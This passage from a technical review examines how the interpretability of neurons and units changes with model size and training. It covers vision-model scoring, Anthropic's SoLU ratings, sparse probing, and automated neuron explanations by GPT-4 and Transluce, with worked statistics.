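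The team then ran a more convincing check, on units that nobody had tested. They picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 and recruited 236 people to take the two-choice test. The predicted averages were 0.99 for the high-scoring units in both models, and 0.63 and 0.59 for the low-scoring ones. People's scores came close to these averages, and the correlation between predicted and actual scores across the new units was 0.85.

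### Scores for 835 models

Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million units from 835 models, leaving out each model's first and last layers. They estimated that testing this many units on people would have cost over a billion dollars. Almost all the models came from timm, a public library.

Average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet scoring highest. One problem with the human experiment was that it took GoogLeNet's units only from the ends of its blocks. The automatic comparison helps with this because it drew on much more of the network.

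The best units in every model scored about 0.95, so the differences between models came mostly from their worst units. In the models with the most varied scores, a separate group of units scored only slightly above 0.5. The four models with the most varied scores were all built mainly from plain linear layers, without convolution or attention, which suggests that a network's design can affect its units' scores considerably.

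More accurate models tended to have lower scores. The correlation with ImageNet accuracy was −0.50 in the team's text and −0.54 in their plot, so accuracy accounts for only a quarter of the variation or slightly more. Some models did well on both measures. A version of ResNet-50 classified 81% of ImageNet photographs correctly and scored 0.901, compared with 69% and 0.908 for GoogLeNet. CAFormer reached 88% and scored 0.864. Scores therefore typically drop only a little as accuracy rises, and some models seem to avoid most of that drop.

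### Layer position, width and training time

Scores start high at the beginning of a network, fall over the first fifth of the layers, rise steadily, then fall again in the last tenth. Wider layers tend to score higher than narrower ones in the same network. Zimmermann and colleagues took this as a hint that widening layers could make models easier to interpret, as the superposition hypothesis would predict.

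These trends are weaker than the reported correlations suggest. For convolutional and linear layers, the scores have a reported correlation of 0.85 with position and 0.94 with width. But the team first sorted the layers into groups (30 for position and five for width) and averaged the scores in each group. Averaging removes most of the variation between layers, so even a faint trend can produce a correlation close to 1. Without the grouping, the correlations are 0.38 for position and 0.26 for width, which means width accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores.

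The width result also compares layers within a network, so it can't show whether a wide network has clearer units than a narrow one. It may also reflect a layer's position rather than its width, since many convolutional networks get wider towards the end. The team noted this possibility. The widened AlexNet is only one old network, but it is better evidence about the effect of width because the researchers changed the width themselves.

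The team also tracked one ResNet-50 through 100 epochs (passes through the training images). Its average score was above chance before training, apparently because many of its random units responded to colour. The score jumped to about 0.93 after the first epoch, then declined for the rest of training while accuracy rose. Most of the initial jump happened in the later layers.

Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes because these quickly improve its predictions. For example, a unit that responds to blue gives weak evidence that a photograph shows a fish. Later, they think, the network replaces these units with more complex ones that are harder for people to understand. Examples from units whose scores fell sharply are consistent with this explanation, but the team presented it as a hypothesis.

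This is perhaps the study's most useful result for separating capability from size, because the network's design, parameter count and training images stayed the same. It suggests that growing capability can make units harder to understand even when the network stays the same size, though it comes from only one training run. After a single epoch, the network scored higher than any of the 835 finished models, so a high score can simply mean that a network has not learned much yet.

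### Why the two methods disagree

GoogLeNet has the highest Machine Interpretability Score of all 835 models, but it came fourth out of five designs in Network Dissection, ahead of only AlexNet. The methods also give different results during training. Bau and colleagues saw object and part detectors emerge in AlexNet after about 10,000 training steps, whereas the ResNet-50's score peaked early and then fell.

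These results are compatible because Network Dissection counts how many concepts from a human vocabulary the units match, while the Machine Interpretability Score measures whether the images that activate a unit look alike. For example, a barely trained layer might have 100 units that respond to shades of blue. Each could have a high Machine Interpretability Score, but Network Dissection would count only one unique detector. If training turned 60 of those units into detectors of 60 different objects and the other 40 into units that respond to unrelated images, the number of unique detectors would rise and the average Machine Interpretability Score would probably fall.

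Bau and colleagues ranked the designs by their last convolutional layer, where object detectors are most common, while the Machine Interpretability Score averages over nearly the whole network. A model could have more object detectors in that last layer but units elsewhere that are harder to understand.

Network Dissection misses concepts outside its vocabulary, such as the corner of a room, which Zhou and colleagues note has no label in Broden. It can also miss units that are too specific. A unit that responds only to the legs of wooden stools may overlap too little with "chair" to count. If more capable models learn finer or stranger concepts, Network Dissection will count fewer of their units as interpretable, even if people could understand them with some effort.

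The score can also overstate how interpretable a unit is. A polysemantic unit that responds to cat faces and car fronts may pass the cut-off for "cat", and its label then leaves out the cars. Zhou and colleagues show a GoogLeNet unit that responds to both horses and dogs, which they describe as a generalisation. That may be right, but overlap with a single label can't distinguish a broad concept from a mixture of two.

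The Machine Interpretability Score isn't limited to a fixed vocabulary, but it can miss concepts that don't have a consistent look. For example, a unit might respond to small lamps in all kinds of rooms. Network Dissection can match the active pixels to the lamps, whereas DreamSim compares whole images and may find little in common. The score can also overrate how understandable a unit is, because DreamSim, like people in the two-choice test, can find the right image by its category alone. The standard score relies on the same extreme images as that test.

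A single number also can't show why a unit scored badly. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes measuring separately how clearly a unit's examples share a common theme and whether they contain several distinct meanings.

The main results from both methods leave open whether units are hard to understand because of the concepts themselves or because of the way units mix them. Zimmermann and colleagues began to examine this by training sparse autoencoders on two layers. In a GoogLeNet layer that already scored 0.912, the autoencoder features were hardly any clearer than the original units. In a less readable ResNet-50 layer, the average score rose from 0.854 for the original units to as much as 0.922 for the features. That gain is more than half the gap between the best and worst of the 835 models, so a model's low score could be due in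 large part to how it stores its concepts.

### Do hundreds of models isolate size?

Including 835 models gives a more precise estimate of a trend, but it doesn't show what causes the trend. As in the nine-model study, the models differ in many ways besides size. For example, they contain different kinds of layer, and linear and convolutional layers mostly score higher than normalisation layers.

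Many of the models are also closely related. The list includes many versions of ResNet-50, for example, so the 835 models provide far fewer than 835 independent pieces of evidence. A family with many published versions can skew the overall trend towards traits specific to that family.

Zimmermann and colleagues reported how scores vary with accuracy but did not analyse parameter count. Accuracy is a poor substitute for parameter count. GoogLeNet, for example, is more accurate than AlexNet but has far fewer parameters. The negative correlation between scores and accuracy could come from larger models, from better training of models of the same size, or from designs that happen to be both accurate and hard to interpret.

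A cleaner test would compare different sizes within one family, such as the tiny, small, base and large versions of ConvNeXt on the list that were all trained on ImageNet alone. If scores fell steadily from the tiny version to the large one, size would be a much better explanation for the decline across the 835 models. If scores stayed level within each family but differed between families, the decline would have more to do with design and training than with size.

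## Human ratings of neurons in language models of 1 to 64 layers

The vision studies compared models that differ in many ways besides size. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic mostly avoided this problem by training a family of language models with the same basic design, from a 1-layer transformer with about 10 million parameters to a 64-layer one with about 50 billion. Three of the researchers then looked at randomly chosen neurons and judged whether they could tell what each one responded to.

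The researchers trained an ordinary model and a modified one at each size, mainly to test whether a new activation function would make neurons easier to understand rather than to study the effect of size. The share of understandable neurons barely changed with size in the ordinary models. It was much higher in the modified models, but dropped in the largest one.

### Softmax linear units

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The neurons in this section all belong to the MLPs. Their activation function is usually GeLU, which is close to x · sigmoid(1.7x) and behaves like a smooth version of ReLU.

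GeLU treats each neuron separately. Elhage and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with a function called softmax, which makes the neurons in a layer compete:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Here x is the list of all the neurons' values. Softmax raises e to the power of each value and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. SoLU, short for softmax linear unit, multiplies each value by its weight.

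Suppose four neurons have the values 4, 1, 4 and 1. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7, 54.6 and 2.7, which add up to about 114.6. Dividing each exponential by this total gives weights of about 0.48, 0.02, 0.48 and 0.02. Multiplying each value by its weight gives outputs of roughly 2, 0, 2 and 0, so the large values have reduced the small ones almost to zero.

Two more of the team's examples show why this should discourage superposition:

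SoLU(4, 0, 0, 0) ≈ (4, 0, 0, 0)

SoLU(1, 1, 1, 1) ≈ (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼)

A feature with its own neuron passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread evenly over four neurons loses three-quarters of its strength. Training should therefore tend to give important features their own neurons.

On its own, SoLU made neurons much easier to understand but hurt performance. The modified models did only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. One would expect this if superposition helps a network perform well. The team recovered the lost performance by adding a layer normalisation step, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard size. Each modified model then performed like an ordinary model 0.95 to 1.05 times its size.

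The normalisation step can also scale a spread-out feature back up after SoLU has shrunk it. Elhage and colleagues came to suspect that this partly explained why performance recovered, and that the modified models still had superposition hidden in their small activations. The raters looked at activations from before this step, where these features would be easy to miss.

### The rating task

For each neuron, a rater saw about 20 snippets of text, each a few paragraphs long, containing tokens that strongly activated the neuron. Shades of red showed how active the neuron was on each token. The rater had one to two minutes to find a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music. The neuron counted as interpretable if that rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

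This is harder than the two-choice task in one respect, because the rater has to come up with a description. But nobody tested whether the description predicted the neuron's activations on new text.

At each of five sizes (1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers), the team rated 60 neurons from the ordinary model and 60 from the modified one. The neurons appeared in random order, and raters didn't know which model each came from, which kept them from favouring the one they had modified. The team doesn't say whether it also mixed neurons from models of different sizes, so the raters may have known how large each neuron's model was.

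### How much the ratings changed with size

In the ordinary models, the share of readable neurons was about 35% at every size, and 33% at 64 layers. In the modified models, it was about 60% from 1 to 40 layers and 42% at 64 layers. The team also rated 60 neurons from a 16-layer model that had the extra normalisation but not SoLU. Its share of readable neurons was about halfway between those of the ordinary and modified models, so SoLU may not account for all of the improvement.

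Sixty neurons is a small sample. At 64 layers, the standard errors of the two shares are

ordinary: √(0.33 × 0.67/60) ≈ 0.061

modified: √(0.42 × 0.58/60) ≈ 0.064

and the standard error of the difference is √(0.061² + 0.064²) ≈ 0.088. The modified model's lead of 9 points is therefore about one standard error. If the two models were equally readable, a gap at least this large would still turn up about three times in ten.

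The 18-point fall in the modified models is stronger evidence. It is two standard errors when comparing the 64-layer model with the 40-layer one alone. The four smaller models all scored about the same, so pooling their 240 neurons is reasonable, and doing so makes the fall about 2.5 standard errors. Chance would produce a change that large about 1% of the time.

| Comparison | Change or gap | Standard error |
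|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models, smaller sizes to 64 layers | −2 points | 6.8 |
| Modified models, smaller sizes to 64 layers | −18 points | 7.1 |
| Modified minus ordinary, at 64 layers | 9 points | 8.8 |
| Shrinkage of the modified models' lead, from 25 points to 9 | 16 points | 9.8 |

These figures are approximate because they rely on rounded percentages and ignore differences between raters. They still suggest that Elhage and colleagues went too far when they described a sharp transition around 50 billion parameters. The evidence for it comes from 60 neurons in one model, and the modified models' lead shrank by only 1.6 standard errors.

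The flat result for ordinary models is also imprecise, since it is compatible with a true fall of about 15 points or a rise of about 11. But the largest model in this family has about 5,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, compared with 13 times in the human study of vision models. If extra neurons steadily reduced superposition, we might expect a large rise over that range, which the ratings rule out.

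### Why the largest modified model scored worse

Elhage and colleagues offered two explanations for the fall. One is that neurons in larger models represent more sophisticated concepts, which would still be interpretable but which a rater is less likely to recognise in a minute or two. When the team browsed the 64-layer model, its concepts did seem more sophisticated to them. The same idea underlies the downward slope at the end of Olah's curve, and Olah did much of the browsing.

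The other explanation is that something about very deep models, or how they train, weakens SoLU's effect. One possible cause is that the team split each layer of its larger models across several chips and applied softmax separately to the neurons on each chip, so neurons competed only with others on the same chip. The team reported that this seemed to make little difference, but it had tested this only informally.

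The ordinary models provide a weak test of the first explanation, since their concepts should also become more sophisticated with size. The modified models lost 30% of their readable neurons. If the ordinary models had lost the same proportion, their share of readable neurons would have fallen from 35% to about 25%. The observed share was 33%, about one and a half standard errors higher, which is slight evidence against the explanation but doesn't rule it out. Giving the raters more time with the same neurons would have been a better test.

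### Raters and top examples

One of the three raters found about 20% of the ordinary models' neurons readable, while the other two found about 40%. All three found about 60% readable in the modified models. When the team discussed the disagreement afterwards, the stricter rater seemed less willing to ignore small activations. The ordinary models' scores therefore varied more between raters than they did across a 5,000-fold increase in parameters.

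The raters also saw only the text that most activated each neuron. They rarely saw text that fit the supposed pattern but didn't activate the neuron, so a neuron that seemed to respond to music might respond only to some kinds of music.

Elhage and colleagues later added a warning to the paper that they had grown more pessimistic about the metric. Top examples show whether a neuron has one meaning when it is strongly active, and the team had hoped this would predict whether it has one meaning in general. Further experiments made them doubt this, especially for models designed to have clean strong activations. The warning therefore applies most to the comparison between modified and ordinary models and less to the comparison across ordinary models of different sizes, though that comparison still covers only their strongest activations.

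The original paper already had some evidence of the problem. A team member sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right", especially when they describe parts of the body. After the normalisation step, the weaker activations were much more likely to be unrelated to left or right. The check was informal because he knew which examples were which.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives an even clearer example from another model, a neuron that responds to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Of its top 20 examples from 10 billion tokens of text, 16 were German words beginning with "Schönhe". That is exactly 80%, so the neuron could have passed Anthropic's test despite being very polysemantic.

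### Searching for known concepts with sparse probes

Gurnee and colleagues picked a concept and asked how many neurons it takes to detect it, rather than picking a neuron and asking what it responds to. They used seven Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on the same text in the same order.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text, such as whether it is in French, from a model's activations. A sparse probe can use at most k neurons. To choose the neurons, Gurnee and colleagues recorded each neuron's average activation on passages in several languages and trained a probe on the 256 most promising. They then repeatedly dropped the neurons with the smallest weights and retrained the probe until one neuron was left. If that neuron detects French about as well as all 256 did, it is close to being a French neuron.

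They measured success with the F1 score, which combines two kinds of accuracy. Suppose 120 passages are in French, and the probe flags 100 passages, of which 90 really are French. Its precision is 90/100 = 0.90 and its recall is 90/120 = 0.75, so

F1 = 2 × 0.90 × 0.75/(0.90 + 0.75) ≈ 0.82

The team did this for more than 100 concepts, including natural and programming languages, parts of speech, compound words such as "social security", and facts about people, such as their occupations. On average, larger models needed fewer neurons to represent a concept, but the pattern varied a lot between concepts.

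Some concepts got a dedicated neuron only in large enough models. These included facts about people and some kinds of context, such as the programming language of a file. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that models learn features roughly in order of how much they help prediction, so only larger models learn the rarer ones.

Models' representations of parts of speech and compound words hardly changed with size, perhaps because even the smallest models had already learned them. The smallest models seemed to need the fewest neurons to represent some very simple properties of the text.

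Other concepts may split as models grow. A small model might have one neuron for text in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting in online posts. Elhage and colleagues saw a similar case, in which a small model's neuron for hexadecimal numbers seemed to become several neurons for particular hexadecimal characters in a larger model. A probe for the original, broad concept would then need more neurons, though a person might find each new neuron as easy to name as the old one.

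A concept can also need several neurons without any superposition. As Gurnee and colleagues point out, a model could represent living female soccer players with three neurons, each responding to only one property (being alive, being female or playing soccer). A probe limited to one neuron would do badly, but a person would understand all three neurons.

### Best neurons and typical neurons

The probing results are compatible with the flat human ratings, because probing picks out the best neuron for a concept, while the raters judged neurons chosen at random. The largest Pythia model has about 524,000 neurons and the smallest has about 12,000, so a search of the largest could find a better French neuron even if the typical neuron were no clearer. Like Network Dissection, probing also misses any concept that isn't on the researchers' list.

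*Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) used some of the same lists of concepts, but on 1,000 randomly chosen neurons from each size of model. It reports that neurons in larger models were less specialised. This may be partly because the lists stay the same while the number of neurons grows. If every model had exactly one neuron for each of nine languages, a randomly chosen neuron would be much less likely to be one of those nine in a larger model.

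A readable neuron may also explain less of what a larger model does. Gurnee and colleagues found a French neuron in both their smallest and largest models. Fixing it at zero raised the smallest model's prediction error on French text by 8%, but the largest model's by only 0.2%. *Learning from Emergence* (2023) treats a similar experiment as support for the hypothesis that having fewer specialised neurons helps large models perform better. That goes well beyond the evidence, since a larger model could have other neurons that do some of the same work.

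There is better evidence that larger models have more neurons dedicated to simple patterns. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied the OPT family of models, which have 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They looked in the first half of each model for neurons that respond to only one to five tokens, such as different spellings of "weather". Larger models generally had more of these neurons, and the largest had 5,351. Voita and colleagues think a model with more neurons can more easily dedicate some to individual words, but there are far too many higher-level concepts for each to have its own neuron. That would help explain why extra neurons didn't noticeably raise the human ratings. The 5,351 neurons are also a very small share of the largest model's total, so a random sample of 60 would probably contain few or none of them.

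### What newer studies have repeated

The models in the 2022 and 2023 studies are now old, and the largest Pythia model was already less than a tenth the size of the leading models of its day. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, observes that researchers have also largely stopped reading neurons directly. This is partly because of polysemanticity and partly because findings about neurons have tended not to carry over from one study to the next. Many researchers now study dictionary features instead, which *Beyond SAEs* (2026) tests with sparse probing. Language models have also taken over much of the work of describing units.

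Some researchers have returned to studying neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model makes its verbs agree with their subjects. Neither they nor Wilam set out to compare models of different sizes.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) is the closest of these newer studies to Gurnee's. It used sparse probes to look for 58 concepts in 12 models, some of which were mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Single neurons inside experts detected concepts better than single neurons in ordinary models. The advantage was greatest in models that use the smallest fraction of their experts for each token.

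Total size doesn't seem to explain this. OLMoE-1B-7B has about 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion for each token. Its single neurons did better than those of OLMo-7B, an ordinary model that uses all 7 billion. However, Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. This prior sorting may have made the experts' neurons look cleaner than they would on all text. The study also used probes for known concepts, so it doesn't repeat Anthropic's human ratings of random neurons.

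## Written explanations of language-model neurons, scored by prediction

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a description of every neuron in an older model, GPT-2 XL. They then measured how well GPT-4 could predict each neuron's activations on new text from the description alone, a test that Anthropic's ratings didn't include.

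Most of the descriptions predicted neuron activity poorly, and scores were lower in later layers and in larger models. A score depends on the neuron, the description, and the model that reads the description, so any of the three could lower it. The lower scores in larger models therefore don't establish that those models are harder to understand, though they look like the clearest evidence so far.

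### From a description to a score

The subject model, whose neurons were to be explained, was GPT-2 XL. It has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers of 6,400 MLP neurons each, or 307,200 neurons in all. GPT-4 was both the explainer, which wrote a description of each neuron, and the simulator, which used that description to predict the neuron's activations.

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) summarises the procedure. The OpenAI team ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and recorded each neuron's activation on every token. They gave GPT-4 the five excerpts that most activated a neuron, with the activation beside each token, and GPT-4 wrote a short phrase such as "words related to retail and stores". They then gave the simulator the phrase and some new excerpts without activations, and it predicted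 the activation on each token on a scale from 0 to 10.

The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Suppose the description is "words for dogs" and the excerpt is "Her old dog chased wolves". The neuron's true activations on the five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. Both lists have a mean of 2. Subtracting it gives −2, −2, 6, −2, 0 for the true values and −2, −2, 8, −2, −2 for the predictions. The correlation is the sum of the products of these pairs, divided by the square root of the product of their sums of squares:

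r = (4 + 4 + 48 + 4 + 0)/√(48 × 80) = 60/62.0 ≈ 0.97

The simulator missed the weak response to "wolves", but this barely lowered the correlation. A false alarm lowers it much more. If the description had been "dogs and chasing" and the simulator had also predicted 10 for "chased", the correlation would have been about 0.53.

Neurons are inactive on most text, so a random sample might contain almost no activations to predict. The team therefore scored each description on ten excerpts, five with very high activations and five chosen at random, according to *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023).

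A description could predict a neuron's activations well but miss the small differences that matter to the rest of the network. Bills and colleagues had a second score for this, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain in their course notes. The team replaced the neuron's true activations with the simulator's predictions and measured how far the model's output moved. They compared this with the change from fixing the neuron at its average value:

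ablation score = 1 − (change in output with predicted activations)/(change in output with the average activation)

A score of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than guessing the average. This test takes a lot of computation, so the team mostly used the correlation after finding that it was a reasonable substitute. They also confirmed that people prefer higher-scoring descriptions.

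### Later layers and larger models

The average score was about 0.15, a correlation at which the predictions account for roughly 2% of the variation in a neuron's activations. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, and Huang and colleagues put the number at about 1,700, or 0.6% of the model's neurons. OpenAI added that most of these high-scoring neurons are not very interesting, and that GPT-4 failed to explain many interesting ones well.

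Scores were lower in deeper layers. Lee and colleagues found most of the 1,000 best-explained neurons in the first few layers, with a spike in the second.

Scores also fell as the subject model grew. Atkinson and Feucht write that the scores "plummet", and OpenAI acknowledged that its technique works poorly for larger models. Neither account gives figures. OpenAI also studied how scores change as a subject model trains, but its summary doesn't include the result.

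OpenAI suggested that larger models may score worse because their later layers are harder to explain. This could produce a steep decline even if size itself made no difference. Imagine that the first 12 layers of any model average 0.30 and all later layers average 0.10. A 12-layer model would then score 0.30, while a 48-layer model would score

(12 × 0.30 + 36 × 0.10)/48 = 0.15

The larger model scores half as high as the smaller one, although its first 12 layers are just as easy to explain. To separate the effect of size from that of depth, researchers would have to compare individual layers across models. It isn't obvious which layers to match, because layer 12 is the last layer of the smaller model but a quarter of the way through the larger one.

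The decline could be compatible with the flat human ratings of Anthropic's ordinary models, though the two seem to conflict. Anthropic's raters only had to find one rule that covered most of a neuron's strongest activations. They could do this just as often in larger models even if the neurons' activations became harder to predict token by token.

### What makes a neuron score badly

An explanation may score poorly because the neuron is polysemantic, so that no single phrase fits it, or because the neuron responds to one concept that is subtle or has no name. A low score can also come from the method rather than the neuron, if the explainer missed a pattern that a better one would find or if the pattern is clear but too complicated for a short phrase.

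GPT-4's limitations partly explain the low scores, but they are probably not the main reason. Contractors also wrote descriptions for the study, and OpenAI found these better than GPT-4's. But Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024), who reused the OpenAI data in *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*, note that the human descriptions had low scores too. More capable explainers got higher scores, though the improvement was slow.

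Lee and colleagues tested whether a clearer prompt would help. The original prompt put an activation after every token, which makes the text hard to read. Their simplest alternative showed the plain excerpt followed by a list of its most activating words. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, this raised the average score for randomly chosen neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, all five prompts scored between 0.119 and 0.124, and the differences were not statistically significant. Since GPT-3.5 matched GPT-4 once it had a better prompt, and neither scored much above 0.12, something other than the explainer seems to have limited the scores. These scores aren't comparable with OpenAI's 0.15, because Lee and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the simulator.

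The simulator is one possible cause of the low scores. Five of the researchers rated descriptions after viewing the neurons' activations in OpenAI's online viewer, without knowing which prompt had produced each description. They gave GPT-4's descriptions an average of about 4.4 out of 5 on a sample of neurons that OpenAI had scored above 0.35. Descriptions of such neurons averaged only about 0.23 in the team's own simulations. Either the simulator made poor use of good descriptions, or the raters were too easily satisfied.

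The best evidence that the neurons themselves are a problem comes from an experiment by Bills and colleagues. They started with a random direction in the activation space of layer 10 and had GPT-4 describe it and simulate its activations. They then held these predictions fixed, adjusted the direction to correlate better with them, asked for a new description, and repeated the cycle. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, higher than about 98.5% of neurons. The average for the layer's neurons was 0.147.

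The explainer, the simulator and the short format were the same for single neurons and for directions, so none of them can explain the gap. Layer 10 contains properties that GPT-4 can describe in a phrase, but they don't correspond to single neurons, as one would expect from superposition. This doesn't mean the whole layer is readable, because the procedure searches for whatever GPT-4 can describe most easily. If a tenth of the layer's concepts were simple and the rest were baffling, the search could still end at the simple ones. The experiment also doesn't show that the network uses these directions.

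OpenAI also found that explanations scored higher for subject models with different activation functions. This fits Anthropic's results with SoLU, since changing how a network stores its concepts made its neurons easier to describe.

Scores also depend on the format of the explanation. Bills and colleagues found neurons that respond to the word "had" only when it describes how things might have gone differently, to a break in a sequence such as 1, 2, 3, 5, or to places where the next word is likely to be "from". A person can understand all of these patterns, but only by looking at the context, and a description that leaves the context out will be too broad. Pichat and colleagues list excessive breadth as a general fault of the descriptions. If neurons in later layers depend more on context, their scores could fall even though their concepts are familiar.

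### An audit of the best descriptions

Even high scores may overstate how well a description fits its neuron. Huang and colleagues randomly selected 300 neurons with scores of at least 0.8 and read each description literally, as a claim that the neuron activates on everything that fits the description and on nothing else.

The researchers tested in two ways whether a neuron matched its description. To measure how often the neuron responded when it should, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each in a sentence. They also searched a large body of text for things that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether these fit the description. In a manual check, over 95% of the test sentences were valid.

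On average, the neurons responded to 64% of the things their descriptions covered, and the descriptions covered 50% of the things that activated the neurons, for an F1 score of 0.56. For example, a neuron described as "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also responded to part of a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

A correlation of 0.8 can hide errors like these because the scoring uses so few excerpts. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the description "years 2000 and 2001". The mistake only lowers the score if "2001" turns up in one of the five random excerpts. If 1% of excerpts contain it, the chance of that is

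1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.05

so the description would get a perfect score about 95% of the time.

This weakness may also distort the comparison between layers, because errors about common words are more likely to be noticed than errors about rare ones. For example, describing the neuron that responds only to hypothetical uses of "had" as responding to the word in general would wrongly predict activity in almost any passage about the past. Neurons that respond to rare words would then look better explained than neurons that respond to common words in special contexts, even if both descriptions were equally inaccurate. Nobody in these studies checked whether this contributes to the decline with depth.

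The audit is strict in counting any activation above zero as a response, whereas OpenAI claimed only that high-scoring descriptions account for most of a neuron's strongest behaviour. Some of the missing 50% may be weak activations that the descriptions were never meant to cover.

Pichat and colleagues offer some evidence that neurons look more coherent than they are when judged only by their strongest activations. They ranked the 100 tokens that most activated each neuron in GPT-2 XL's first two layers, then measured how similar in meaning each token was to the next. Similarity tended to rise towards the top of the ranking, although the trend was weak and did not hold for every neuron. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) cites other studies in which descriptions based only on the highest activations proved fragile and easy to manipulate.

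Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons affect the model's output as their descriptions imply. For example, GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron represents the year, setting its activation to the value it has for "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. The team ran similar tests for numbers, verbs, times and places. Neurons chosen for their GPT-4 descriptions generally had no more effect than neurons chosen at random, except for some number neurons. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words had much more effect, but it took hundreds of them, and the team never found a task in which changing one neuron was enough.

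They concluded that single neurons are probably the wrong thing to describe, and they also doubted that ordinary language is precise enough for the descriptions. More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contain the phrase "related to". The description "mentions of pizza and related food items" could cover all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. They suggested that a program might make a better description than a phrase, because it would have only one meaning.

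A good score doesn't guarantee that a network has learned what the explanation describes. Researchers now use similar scores for dictionary features, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) presents a system for describing them in bulk. But *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that features from transformers with random parameters can score about as well as features from trained ones, so some of what makes a unit easy to describe must come from the text or the network's design.

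### Later layers of BERT

Explanations also get worse with depth in BERT, an earlier language model than GPT-2 XL. Atkinson and Feucht summarise *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language With Language Models*, in which Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023) studied directions in BERT rather than neurons. Other researchers had found these directions with dictionary learning, a forerunner of today's sparse autoencoders.

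For each direction, a language model summarised the short phrases that most activated the direction. The same model then wrote new text to fit the summary. The score was the difference between the direction's average activation on this text and on unrelated text, measured in standard deviations. If the averages were 3 and 1 and the standard deviation was 2, the score would be 1. When Singh and colleagues tried the method on artificial units whose meaning they knew, it recovered the right description 88% of the time. Its descriptions of the BERT directions also scored higher than human ones.

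The scores still fell in BERT's later layers. Dictionary learning should remove much of the overlap between concepts, so polysemantic neurons can't be the whole reason that deeper layers are harder to explain. Later layers may represent concepts that are harder to put into words. But the method also depends heavily on the length of the phrases, and longer phrases take more computation. A direction that tracks the topic or tone of a paragraph would be hard to identify from a few words, even if that topic or tone were easy to describe.

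Singh and colleagues applied the same method to voxels, the small blocks of brain tissue that a scanner measures, in people listening to or reading language. Voxels scored far below BERT's early layers and about the same as its middle layers. This fits Filan's point that a system can use ordinary concepts that are hard to find inside it. The comparison is rough because scanner signals are noisy and every voxel contains many cells.

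### Transluce's trained explainer

If weak explainers caused the decline with depth, better ones should remove it. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the interpretability research group Transluce trained a model specifically to explain neurons. They used it to describe all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer chat model.

The team first had GPT-4o-mini write 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 randomly chosen neurons. They used a simulator, which they had also trained for the task, to pick the description that best predicted each neuron's activations. They then trained GPT-4o-mini to produce descriptions like the ones selected. The trained version wrote 25 descriptions of each neuron in the model, and the team kept the best one. The database cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron.

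One neuron shows why it helps to try several descriptions. The texts that activated it most strongly included a financial notice in capital letters, a passage in Russian and an Italian sentence about black holes. Four of the five descriptions the team printed were guesses such as "specific terms related to technical information", and none of these scored above 0.28. The fifth, which identified the word fragments "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", scored 0.86. A rater who had only a minute or two might easily have called this neuron unreadable.

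The team also tested the explainer against a human expert on 100 random neurons. The expert, one of the researchers, spent about 3.6 minutes on each and could revise a description after seeing its score. The trained explainer still did better, though it had 25 attempts at each neuron and the expert averaged three.

| Subject model and neurons | Who wrote the descriptions | Simulator | Average score |
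|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 960 random neurons | GPT-3.5, original prompt | GPT-3.5 | 0.096 |
| Same neurons | GPT-3.5, simplest prompt | GPT-3.5 | 0.125 |
| GPT-2 XL, 480 random neurons | GPT-4, original prompt | GPT-3.5 | 0.121 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 100 random neurons | Human expert | Trained | 0.55 |
| Same neurons | Trained explainer | Trained | 0.61 |
| Same neurons | Human expert | Untrained | 0.34 |
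| Same neurons | Trained explainer | Untrained | 0.38 |

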